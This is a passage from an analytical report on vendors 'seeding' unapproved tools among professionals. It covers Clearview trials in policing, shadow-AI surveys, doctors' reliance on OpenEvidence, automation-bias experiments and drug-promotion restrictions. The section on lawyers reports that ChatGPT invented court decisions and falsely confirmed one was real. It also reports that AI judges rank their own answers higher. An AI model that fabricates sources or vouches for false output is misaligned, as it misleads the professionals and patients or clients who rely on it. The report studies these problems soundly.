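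BuzzFeed News obtained data on Clearview searches made between 2018 and February 2020. More than 7,000 people at 1,803 publicly funded agencies had run almost 340,000 searches, an average of nearly 50 each, raised by some heavy users. When reporters contacted every agency, 337 confirmed that employees had tested or used the software, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not respond. The data came from an anonymous source, and Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed it. Some searches were demonstrations or officers looking up colleagues, so the count shows how far the software had spread but not how often it affected an investigation.

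Many chiefs did not know that their officers were using Clearview. Officials at 34 public bodies told BuzzFeed News that they had found employees using it without approval, and 69 bodies denied any use before looking further and finding some. In Chula Vista, California, a police captain insisted that officers couldn't sign up for such a tool on their own, then discovered that a few had done so in 2019 and had used it to investigate threats against schools. In Tacoma, Washington, one officer ran nearly 800 searches during a year-long free trial.

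A ban on facial recognition can be hard to enforce. Elected leaders in Alameda, California, voted to ban it in December 2019, but police officers kept using Clearview until at least February 2020. City officials had trouble tracing this use because it was through free trials. The Los Angeles Police Department banned commercial facial recognition after learning from BuzzFeed News that more than 25 of its officers had run nearly 475 unauthorised searches. A police department could block Clearview's website on its own devices, as California's Department of Justice did, but officers could still use their own phones.

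A free trial can partly serve as a pilot, and some officers did discover during the trials that the product was not good enough. The police chief of Wilson's Mills, North Carolina, searched for two people he knew and got no matches. Police in Texarkana, Texas, stopped after a few months because of doubts about reliability and privacy. Fort Wayne, Indiana, paid $4,000 for a year but used the software infrequently because it rarely returned a match, and was reconsidering the contract.

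An officer running a trial could not tell from the search results whether Clearview had collected its images lawfully. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021) concluded that it had not, because the company had never asked people for consent. The Commissioner had investigated the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, whose members had used two paid licences and 17 free trial accounts.

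In January 2020 the RCMP told the Commissioner that it did not use Clearview. It acknowledged using the software the following month, after news broke that someone had stolen the company's client list. In May it estimated that its members had used it 78 times, but Clearview's records showed 521 searches. The RCMP said that a single "use" could involve several searches for the same person, such as photographs of a child victim at different ages. The Commissioner accepted that this was possible but found that about 85% of the searches remained unaccounted for. Only about 6% appeared to be for identifying child victims, which the RCMP had described as the main purpose.

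As at Mount Sinai, the vendor had the count. The RCMP had asked its members to recall what they had done, while Clearview had logged every search. An employer investigating a seeded tool may therefore depend on the cooperation of the company it is investigating.

The Commissioner ruled that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act by collecting information that Clearview had obtained unlawfully. The RCMP disagreed, arguing that the Act did not require it to verify a supplier's legal compliance and that it lacked the expertise to do so. It is true that no investigator could be expected to audit a database of three billion images, but that is a good reason to have specialists look at a new tool before anyone uses it. The RCMP accepted the Commissioner's recommendations anyway. The Commissioner expects any institution that collects sensitive personal information to have five controls:

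- Training for decision-makers on the legal limits.
- A way of tracking new kinds of data collection.
- Checkpoints that alert decision-makers when a new tool may need a legal assessment.
- Assessments that staff complete before the collection begins.
- Monitoring that keeps employees within what the institution has approved.

Swedish police said that a few employees had used Clearview without prior authorisation, according to *Swedish DPA* (2021), a notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The Swedish privacy regulator, IMY, fined the police authority, not the employees, 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) after finding that it had processed biometric data unlawfully and had carried out no impact assessment. An employer can therefore be liable for a tool it never chose, and it can't protect itself by not asking what its staff use. The Dutch regulator later fined Clearview itself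 €30.5 million, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*.

Unofficial use can also hide a tool from the people it affects. Defendants can't challenge a facial recognition match they don't know about. A lawyer for a protester in Miami learned that the police had used Clearview to identify his client only when a local television station reported it. In 2019 an officer in Springfield, Illinois, asked a colleague in Florida whether to name the software in reports or "keep it vague".

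After March 2020, Clearview required officers to get a superior's approval for a free trial and required their agency to appoint an administrator to monitor use. In 2021, Utah's legislature passed a bill that barred state agencies from accepting free trials of such software.

### How common unapproved use is

Outside policing, most of the evidence is self-reported. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide, in which 58% of employees said they regularly used AI at work. Of these, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. In the same survey, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they had used it.

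The sample is large enough that sampling error is small, but respondents may have misremembered or been reluctant to admit breaking policy. The survey covered workers of all kinds, and a breach could be as minor as asking a chatbot to shorten an email. It is good evidence that employees often choose their own AI tools, but weaker evidence that doctors or police officers do so when making serious decisions.

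In *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians*, Pungitore and Mosier (2026) surveyed people at an Arizona medical school and its teaching hospital between May and June 2026. Of the 44 respondents, 43 had used AI for work in the previous six months. All 43 had used an AI tool other than the one the institution provided, which drafts patient notes. Of the 44 respondents, 28 had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and 28 had used AI for diagnosis or clinical decisions, a category that included OpenEvidence.

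The survey found that 98% of respondents used AI, but only 2.2% of the roughly 2,000 eligible people responded. The researchers could send just one email, and clinicians who like AI were probably more inclined to answer it. If none of the others used AI, the true share would be about 2%, and if all of them did, it would be almost 100%. The 98% figure is therefore nearly useless as an estimate of how many clinicians there use AI. The survey is more informative about the range of uses, which ran from writing letters and emails to getting help with diagnosis.

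In 2025, a larger survey of 1,000 American physicians by the career service Offcall found that 45% used OpenEvidence, nearly three times the share who used ChatGPT. That fits OpenEvidence's own figures better than Arizona's 98% does, but it doesn't show how many of the doctors had their employer's approval to use it.

For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. Interviewees at 26 of them described unapproved AI use as common, and some guessed that 80% or 90% of staff did it. It had begun before the organisations provided approved tools and continued afterwards, so offering an official alternative does not necessarily end it. The interviewees reported no use in safety-critical operations and no major incidents.

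The remaining organisation had blocked unapproved AI tools early and reported no shadow use. Blocking may well have worked there, but the police captain in Chula Vista was just as confident before he checked, and managers can't easily see what staff do on their own phones.

None of these studies separates tools that vendors gave to professionals from tools that professionals found themselves, so none can show how much shadow AI results from seeding. Clearview's free trials and OpenEvidence's growth at Mount Sinai are better evidence because the vendors' strategies are known, but two cases can't show how often seeding works.

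### Doctors with no committee to bypass

Many doctors don't have an institution that would review AI tools for them. Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, calls himself sceptical of AI but was reassured that OpenEvidence bases its answers on peer-reviewed research. He first asked it factual questions and now uses it as "a consultant, a thought partner" that challenges his reasoning. According to the Miami Herald, the technology has won over several doctors in smaller and rural practices, including Long.

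McLeod Health took almost a year and used 25 evaluators to choose an AI scribe. A practice with two or three doctors could never do that, so without free accounts its doctors would often have no AI tool and would rely on textbooks, calls to specialists or a paid reference service. If the free tool gives better answers than those, patients are worse off for every year their doctors wait. This is the best argument for seeding, and it doesn't depend on the vendor's motives.

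The argument does not excuse a vendor for bypassing Mount Sinai, which has a department devoted to AI. The argument also depends on who bears the risk. Small police forces were among Clearview's earliest users, and in Mountain Brook, Alabama, a city of about 20,000 people, officials ran nearly 590 searches. Such forces are unlikely to have specialists who can assess facial recognition. But a patient usually stands to gain from a tool that helps her doctor, while a person wrongly matched in a police search can only be harmed by it.

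The lack of review matters even for rural doctors. Long went from looking up facts to discussing his reasoning, which is a riskier use, and in a small practice no one else is responsible for checking whether the tool is good enough for it. A national approval scheme could do that checking once for everybody. OpenEvidence's December offer covers small practices as well as hospitals, so they can get the institutional privacy agreement that doctors signing up alone don't, but signing that agreement doesn't involve testing the tool's answers.

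### Institutions that approve without testing

Going through the institution doesn't guarantee proper testing either. The RCMP bought its two paid Clearview licences itself, but eight months after it began using the software, it had completed only the checklist for deciding whether a privacy assessment was necessary. Cedars-Sinai had a review committee but chose to launch OpenEvidence across the organisation without a pilot. In England, some members of the panels that bought AI for chest scans doubted they could tell the competing products apart.

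Institutions have a clearer advantage in correcting mistakes after adoption. Once the Los Angeles police department knew about unauthorised facial recognition, it could ban it for every officer. The RCMP set up a programme to examine new investigative technology before officers use it. A hospital that learns of a fault in an AI tool can warn all its clinicians, restrict the tool or disconnect it from the patient record, whereas a doctor who finds the same fault in her free account can tell the vendor and a few colleagues.

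Official approval can also make users less careful. At the University of Texas Medical Branch, clinicians reach OpenEvidence from the patient record with their ordinary hospital login. A doctor who was wary of a free app on her phone might reasonably conclude that the hospital has tested it. If the hospital adopted the tool largely because many doctors were already using it, the doctors and the hospital are relying on each other's judgement without having checked the answers.

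A hospital could avoid this fairly cheaply by testing the tool before connecting it. It could take 200 questions that its own doctors have recently asked, have specialists grade the answers without knowing which product they came from, and interview doctors who tried the tool and gave it up. Existing use would help by supplying both the questions and the former users.

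## From regular use to uncritical reliance

A doctor who consults an AI tool several times a day can't check every answer thoroughly without wasting much of her time. If 2% of the answers are wrong and each check takes three minutes, she would spend two and a half hours checking for each mistake she found. If the error rate fell to 0.5%, she would spend ten hours. It makes sense to check less as a tool improves, except where a mistake could seriously hurt a patient.

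### How habit displaces checking

A doctor can use a tool every day and learn little about how often it is wrong. If 2% of its answers are wrong, a physician who asks 37 questions a month, the average on OpenEvidence, has a 47% chance of getting no wrong answers in a given month. The tool will also seem more accurate to her than it is, because she counts the mistakes she misses as correct answers. If she checks less, she notices fewer mistakes, and the tool seems more reliable.

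Doctors seem to check the sources that OpenEvidence cites mainly when an answer surprises them. Most of the doctors NBC News asked said so, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. The evidence is thin, because NBC spoke to only a little over two dozen people, and some of them were administrators, students and researchers, as beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool* shows. But the habit is plausible, and it catches errors only when the doctor knows enough to be surprised, which is less likely with the many questions outside her own field.

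Citations can make an unchecked answer feel checked. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 references that the tool returned to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts, but did not test whether the references supported the tool's answers. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, also found no invented citations, but it did find errors of interpretation in answers whose citations were accurate. A doctor who clicks a link only to confirm that the paper exists is therefore checking for an error the tool almost never makes, and would have to read the paper to catch a misinterpretation.

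The evidence that time pressure causes uncritical reliance is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, notes that earlier experiments disagree and suggests that the effect depends on the task. The evidence that effort matters is better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work and when they already had a favourable view of AI.

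Some regular users stay critical. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from general chatbots, but he told Spichak (2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*) that it would be "crazy" to follow every recommendation for every patient.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The experiment closest to everyday chatbot use is a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Participants did not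 have to use the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The group with sound advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group with flawed advice.

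These averages understate the effect of flawed advice, because the second group also received three cases with sound advice. If it did as well as the first group on those, it must have correctly diagnosed about 62% of the cases with flawed advice (2 × 76.1 − 90.5), nearly 29 points below the first group's score.

The trial had no group that worked without AI. Good advice may have lifted the first group above what its members could have achieved alone, so part of the gap may be help that the second group didn't get. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include an unaided comparison. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below what they managed unaided. The Pakistani trial also can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it, as Sánchez (2026)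 points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis.

Sánchez also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that imitates the way trust builds up. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a real product's would be, and no patient depended on the readings, so we can learn little about ordinary screening from the size of the drop. The experiment does show that experience reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

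A tool can also mislead by leaving something out. Ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. They seem to have taken the absence of a prompt to mean there was no cancer. A similar problem arises when a tool withholds its least reliable predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this protected clinicians from bad advice overall but led them to miss more true cases.

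Less expert users generally do worse. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the right answer 62.5% of the time when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, and their confidence did not track the software's accuracy. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with 20 trainee radiologists, the more senior trainees were much less susceptible, though the group was too small to give more than a rough idea of the difference. Doctors within ten years of graduating are among the heaviest users of OpenEvidence relative to their numbers, so the tool is especially popular with doctors who may be worse at spotting its mistakes.

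### Reasons to doubt the laboratory results

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. People who earn money by finishing quickly have little reason to question a suggestion. Studies in which experts did something close to their real work found much weaker automation bias or none.

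*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that found no sign that doctors copied from the AI. A chatbot prepared material for specialists before they saw the patient. The researchers then tried to tell from the doctors' notes who had received this help, and did barely better than chance. However, the similarity of the notes can't show whether the doctors would have caught a mistake planted in the chatbot's material.

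Doctors also follow bad advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports another randomised study, in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. It may therefore be fair to compare OpenEvidence with a colleague, who is also sometimes wrong. But an AI tool that is wrong about a drug can mislead thousands of doctors in the same week, whereas a mistaken colleague misleads only a few.

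Doctors can also trust AI too little. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of the physicians use GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that some doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. If so, telling doctors to be more sceptical would make their diagnoses worse. They need to tell good advice from bad, which is hard when checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

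### Losing the skill to check

Uncritical reliance would be more dangerous if it also eroded the skills doctors need to check the AI's output. Sánchez's search found one direct study of this, by Budzyń and colleagues, in four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to highlight adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

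The study compared two periods and did not randomise anyone, so a change in the kind of patient or in the season could explain some of the fall. The plausible range for the decline is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers did not follow the doctors long enough to find out whether the skill came back.

Even if the 6-point loss is real, patients could still be better off overall. In a randomised trial of AI-assisted colonoscopy, the detection rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain of 14.4 points. If both effects held in the same clinic, it would find more adenomas than before as long as it used the AI in more than about 29% of its procedures (6 / (6 + 14.4)). Another trial found a gain of 8.8 points, which would raise the threshold to about 41%. Patients lose when their doctor has come to depend on the AI and has to work without it. Any European doctors who had come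 to depend on OpenEvidence were in that position when it withdrew from the European Union.

There is no comparable measurement for doctors who use chatbots. A mid-career doctor in Missouri told NBC that OpenEvidence was already harming students' ability to sort signals from noise, but that is one person's impression, and older doctors have often worried about what younger ones no longer learn. The problem is also different, because students may never acquire a skill, while the Polish endoscopists partly lost one they already had.

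### How accurate the tools are

Nobody has published a reliable error rate for OpenEvidence in ordinary use, so it is unclear how much checking its answers need. The Miami Herald reports that studies, including one by Mayo Clinic researchers, have found its answers generally accurate. The review of 11 studies found that it did best on structured questions with a clear guideline, was less consistent on complex cases, and often reinforced what the doctor had already decided. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes medication errors, including a dangerously high dose and misread research.

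Bruce reports that in September 2026 a new OpenEvidence model, Darwin, became the first to score 100% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. But doctors mostly ask about treatment, and Jeannot notes in *OpenEvidence* that most published evaluations concern diagnosis and exam questions.

Two studies from 2026 compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose models and reached opposite conclusions. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone and his colleagues reported in Nature Medicine in June that general models beat OpenEvidence on all three tests, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenEvidence first on all five measures in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*.

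| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 from MedQA, 500 from the HealthBench benchmark, 100 that physicians had put to a language model | 620 that physicians had put to OpenEvidence, 187 from HealthBench |
| Graders | Three AI models for the benchmarks, 12 physicians for the real questions | 149 physicians, each grading questions from their own specialty |
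| Method | Graders scored each answer by itself | Graders saw two answers side by side and chose the better |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| OpenEvidence's role | Alleges that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest | Ran the survey and paid the graders |

The most obvious difference is the source of the questions. Feng and colleagues say that the real questions in the Nature Medicine study came from an organisation's ChatGPT account, while theirs came from OpenEvidence. Doctors may send different kinds of question to each tool, and each company presumably tunes its product to what its own users ask. If so, each study favoured the tool whose users supplied its questions.

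This can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI created. In the Nature Medicine study, GPT-5.2 scored 88 out of 100 on it and OpenEvidence scored 62.6. When Feng's physicians compared answers to HealthBench questions, they preferred OpenEvidence's on accuracy more often than its competitors', by 14 percentage points. The tools had changed between the two studies, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both, and it went from well ahead of OpenEvidence to behind it.

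The grading may explain more, because AI models favour their own answers. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer Feng's 620 questions and then rank all eight answers to each question, with authorship hidden. They compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that same answer, so the answer's quality cancels out. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average.

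A panel of AI judges could therefore have helped the general models on the benchmarks in Nature Medicine. It can't explain the results on the 100 real questions, where physicians who didn't know which tool had written an answer also preferred the general models. AI judges don't always mark OpenEvidence down, either. In Feng's study they generally agreed with the physicians that it was best, although they disagreed about the order of the others. Two serious possible explanations for the studies' different results remain: the choice between scoring answers singly and comparing them in pairs, and the small number of physician graders in the Nature Medicine study. Length also played a part in Feng's study. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons and came last, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one.

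Both studies involve possible conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence says that the NYU researchers had asked for access to its technology to build a competing product and published their paper after the company declined. Oermann stands by the results and says that the team disclosed relevant interests as the journal and their institution require. In Feng's study, OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. None of the researchers works for the company, and Feng analyzed the data without knowing which system was which. But two of the researchers, Patel and Jena, also wrote the JAMA study of OpenEvidence's users with company employees.

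Feng's result still deserves some weight, because physicians without an account also preferred OpenEvidence. It led on accuracy by 23 points among them and by 34 points among account holders, so familiarity may explain part of the lead but probably not all of it.

Neither study counted how often a tool gives wrong answers to real questions. A doctor who prefers one answer to another may be choosing between two good answers or two bad ones. Feng's graders took a median of about two minutes per comparison, which is enough time to judge whether an answer looks right to a specialist but rarely enough to look anything up. When they could see the citations, they rated OpenEvidence 60 points ahead on how easy its answers were to verify. A busy doctor may feel no need to check an answer that looks easy to verify.

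### Invented cases in court

Lawyers ran into a cruder version of this problem earlier. In 2023 a New York lawyer in Mata v. Avianca filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and accepted the answer that it was. A colleague signed the brief without reading the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. By the end of 2025 legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed more than 500 court decisions worldwide involving invented citations or other AI fabrications.

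Judges' own staff have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained errors such as invented quotations. They later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both drafts had gone out before the usual review. Neals's chambers prohibited this use of AI, but the rule failed, as the bans on Clearview had, because the person in charge did not know that anyone was using the tool.

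We can't infer from these cases how often professionals fail to check, because the database contains only the failures that somebody caught. But the cases show how far checking can lapse even when it is easy. Anyone with a legal database can expose an invented case in minutes, and the lawyer on the other side has good reason to try. A doctor has no opponent reading her notes, and finding out that an AI has misread a real clinical trial takes much longer. Medical negligence claims involving AI are only starting to appear. According to a September 2026 article by Sokol, cited by Sánchez, the body that handles negligence claims for the NHS in England had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

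### How many errors get through

Doctors asked OpenEvidence 30 million questions in May 2026. If 2% of the answers were wrong, which is an assumed rate, doctors would have received 600,000 wrong answers that month. They would have missed 180,000 of these if they caught 70%, and 540,000 if they caught 10%. The table repeats the calculation for better tools.

| Share of answers wrong | Wrong answers a month | Get through if doctors catch 70% | Get through if doctors catch 10% | Difference |
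|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600,000 | 180,000 | 540,000 | 360,000 |
| 1% | 300,000 | 90,000 | 270,000 | 180,000 |
| 0.5% | 150,000 | 45,000 | 135,000 | 90,000 |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 18,000 |

The difference shrinks in proportion to the error rate, so careful checking matters less as the tools improve. But better tools also encourage people to check less. If an improvement led doctors to catch 10% of errors where they used to catch 70%, the tool's error rate would have to fall by two-thirds, to about 0.67%, to keep the number of uncaught errors the same. Growth in use also increases the number of uncaught errors. The number of questions nearly doubled in the six months to May 2026, which would nearly cancel out a halving of the error rate.

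The share of errors that doctors catch will also vary with the question. If they caught 70% of errors in their own field and 10% elsewhere, and half of their questions came from elsewhere, they would catch 40% overall and miss 360,000 errors.

An AI error that gets past the doctor doesn't always harm the patient. Some errors concern trivial matters, and sometimes the doctor has already decided to do something else. Doctors also make mistakes without AI. Sánchez cites an estimate that about 5% of American adults who receive outpatient care experience a diagnostic error each year. That rate and an AI tool's error rate measure different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but a tool that is wrong 2% of the time could still prevent more mistakes than it causes.

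### Whether seeded users check less

No published study appears to have compared how carefully people check a tool a vendor gave them with how carefully they check one their employer supplied. The available evidence is indirect and mixed.

Seeded users may check AI output less, partly because the most enthusiastic professionals tend to sign up first. In the experiment with 2,784 participants, those with a favourable view of AI corrected fewer of its mistakes. Seeded users may also have had no training and no warning about known faults. But training may not help much. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of it, probably more than most hospitals would provide, and wrong advice still misled them.

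On the other hand, users may be less careful with a tool that their employer has approved, and approval doesn't mean that anyone has tested it. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a model from Epic, the company that makes their record system, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No independent researcher had evaluated it. When researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't work out either figure.

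How carefully a professional checks a tool's answers probably depends less on how she got the tool than on her expertise, the number of correct answers she has already seen and the time a check takes. Seeding could still increase the number of uncaught errors by increasing use. If free access accounted for 10 million of the 30 million monthly questions, 2% of the answers were wrong, and doctors checked these answers as carefully as the rest, catching 70% of the errors, seeding would add 60,000 uncaught errors a month. It would also add whatever benefit came from the 9.8 million correct answers.

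A small trial at Cambridge Health Alliance in Massachusetts may show how often checking an AI tool's answer changes a doctor's conclusion. Syfrah's copy of the registry entry, last updated in February 2026, lists a target of 20 trainee doctors and no results. Each trainee asks OpenEvidence a question that has come up in practice and writes down a conclusion, then checks a standard reference and records whether the conclusion changed. Because the protocol requires the check, the trial can't show how often trainees would do it unprompted.

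Now that OpenEvidence is offering every American hospital a free connection, researchers could give the same case with a planted error to doctors who use a personal account and to doctors whose hospital has installed the tool. To reliably detect a difference between 70% and 60%, they would need about 350 doctors in each group, roughly 16 times the size of the groups in Pakistan. A better design would follow the same doctors before and after their hospital connects. OpenEvidence could also easily measure how often doctors open the sources, since its logs presumably record this.

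## Restricting visits, samples and gifts

If seeding adds to uncaught errors mainly by increasing use, an employer could try to keep vendors away from its staff. Hospitals, clinics and medical schools have tried this with drug companies, and researchers have measured what happened to prescribing.

### What the rules forbid

Some organisations restrict visits from sales representatives. According to Lexchin, ProHealth, a medical group with 90 locations in Connecticut, does not allow them, and the Kelsey-Seybold clinics in the Houston area admit a representative only if a doctor asks for one. Twelve doctors at a family medicine teaching unit in Toronto unanimously agreed to refuse samples. The University of California, Davis, forbids its medical staff to accept any gift from drug sales staff, including pens and mugs. Vermont, Massachusetts and Minnesota have passed laws banning most gifts to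 doctors.

Medical schools apply similar rules to students, who have not yet formed prescribing habits. American Medical News (2013) reported that the share of American schools with gift bans rose from 13% in 2008 to 53% in 2011–12.

These rules all restrict promotion but not prescribing, so a doctor who never meets a representative can still prescribe any drug the representative would have recommended.

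### Prescribing at 19 medical centres

The largest evaluation of such restrictions, by Ian Larkin, George Loewenstein and colleagues, appeared in JAMA in 2017. They studied 19 academic medical centres, which are hospitals attached to medical schools, in five American states. All 19 restricted sales visits at some point between 2006 and 2012. The researchers compared 2,126 doctors at these centres, before and after the restrictions began, with 24,593 similar doctors in the same regions who faced no restrictions. The data covered 16 million prescriptions for 262 drugs in eight classes.

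Before the restrictions, the average promoted drug had 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class. Its share then fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison group, while the share of the average unpromoted drug rose by 0.84 points from 14.2%. A doctor writing 1,000 prescriptions in a class would therefore write about 17 fewer for a typical promoted drug. *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps’ Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior* (Rea, 2017) reports the fall as 8.7% of the drug's earlier share.

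The effect varied widely between drugs. According to I.M. Matters' *Restrictions on drug detailing may lead to less prescribing* (2017), promoted drugs for insomnia, acid reflux and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder each lost more than five points. Those for depression, high blood pressure and high cholesterol lost between 0.84 and 2.32 points. Diabetes drugs and antipsychotics showed no significant change, and neither did ten of the 19 centres.

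Eleven centres restricted gifts, limited representatives' access to the building and had a way of enforcing both rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of them, but at only one of the eight other centres. If every centre had been equally likely to show a change, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur about 1.5% of the time. However, large centres are more likely to show a significant change because they have more doctors to measure.

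The study can't show which of the three rules caused the effect. Larkin told Rea that no centre had completely barred sales visits and that the most common rule was a ban on meals and other small gifts. He thinks this may mean gifts matter a good deal, which fits the research on meals.

Rules without enforcement may do little because people don't know them. Fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, could describe their institution's policy, according to Lexchin. A French charter requires representatives to mention side effects, but they rarely do. After the scandal over the drug Mediator, the French social affairs inspectorate concluded that there was "no alternative to banning pharmaceutical detailing", as the independent French drug bulletin Prescrire reported.

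The main reason to doubt that the restrictions caused the change is that the 19 centres chose their own rules. A hospital that bans sponsored lunches may also be pushing its doctors toward generics in other ways, and the comparison group can't correct for that. The American industry's trade association also told its members to stop giving noneducational gifts and some free meals, as Pew Charitable Trusts notes, so doctors in the comparison group were probably receiving fewer gifts too, which would make the restrictions look less effective than they were. Larkin concedes that the study cannot definitively prove that the policies caused the change.

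The lack of effect on antipsychotics was probably not due to chance. *Antipsychotic prescribing* (Anderson, Huskamp and colleagues, 2015) compared 2,464 psychiatrists at 101 academic centres with 11,201 psychiatrists elsewhere. At centres that followed at least seven of nine recommended policies, the odds of prescribing a heavily promoted antipsychotic fell by 5% relative to centres that never did, or roughly one percentage point on a share of about 64%. In the same comparison, the odds of prescribing new or reformulated antipsychotics rose by 39%, the opposite of what the policies were meant to achieve. The share of these newer drugs doubled from 5.3% to 11.1% during this period, so there were changes in prescribing that the policies could have influenced.

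### Doctors who trained under the rules

Restrictions might work better on people who have not yet met many representatives. In *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing*, King, Essick and colleagues studied 14 American medical schools that had restricted gifts by 2004. They compared what graduates who had studied under the rules prescribed in 2008 and 2009 with what those who had left before the rules began prescribed. To allow for general differences between older and younger doctors, they added matched graduates of 20 schools that adopted such rules only in 2008. The table gives the share of prescriptions that went to two new drugs rather than older ones in the same class.

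| Group | Vyvanse (a stimulant) | Invega (an antipsychotic) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 schools, graduated before the rules | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| 14 schools, graduated under the rules | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Comparison schools, earlier graduates | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| Comparison schools, later graduates | 9.1% | 1.4% |

For Vyvanse, the share was 1.5 points lower among graduates who had studied under the rules, while at the comparison schools it was 0.8 points higher among later graduates. This gives a difference-in-differences estimate of a 2.3-point reduction. The estimated reduction for Invega is 1.4 points. After adjusting for specialty, method of payment and other factors, King and colleagues estimated that training under the rules lowered the odds of prescribing Vyvanse by 56% and Invega by 75%. They found no significant effect for a third new drug, the antidepressant Pristiq.

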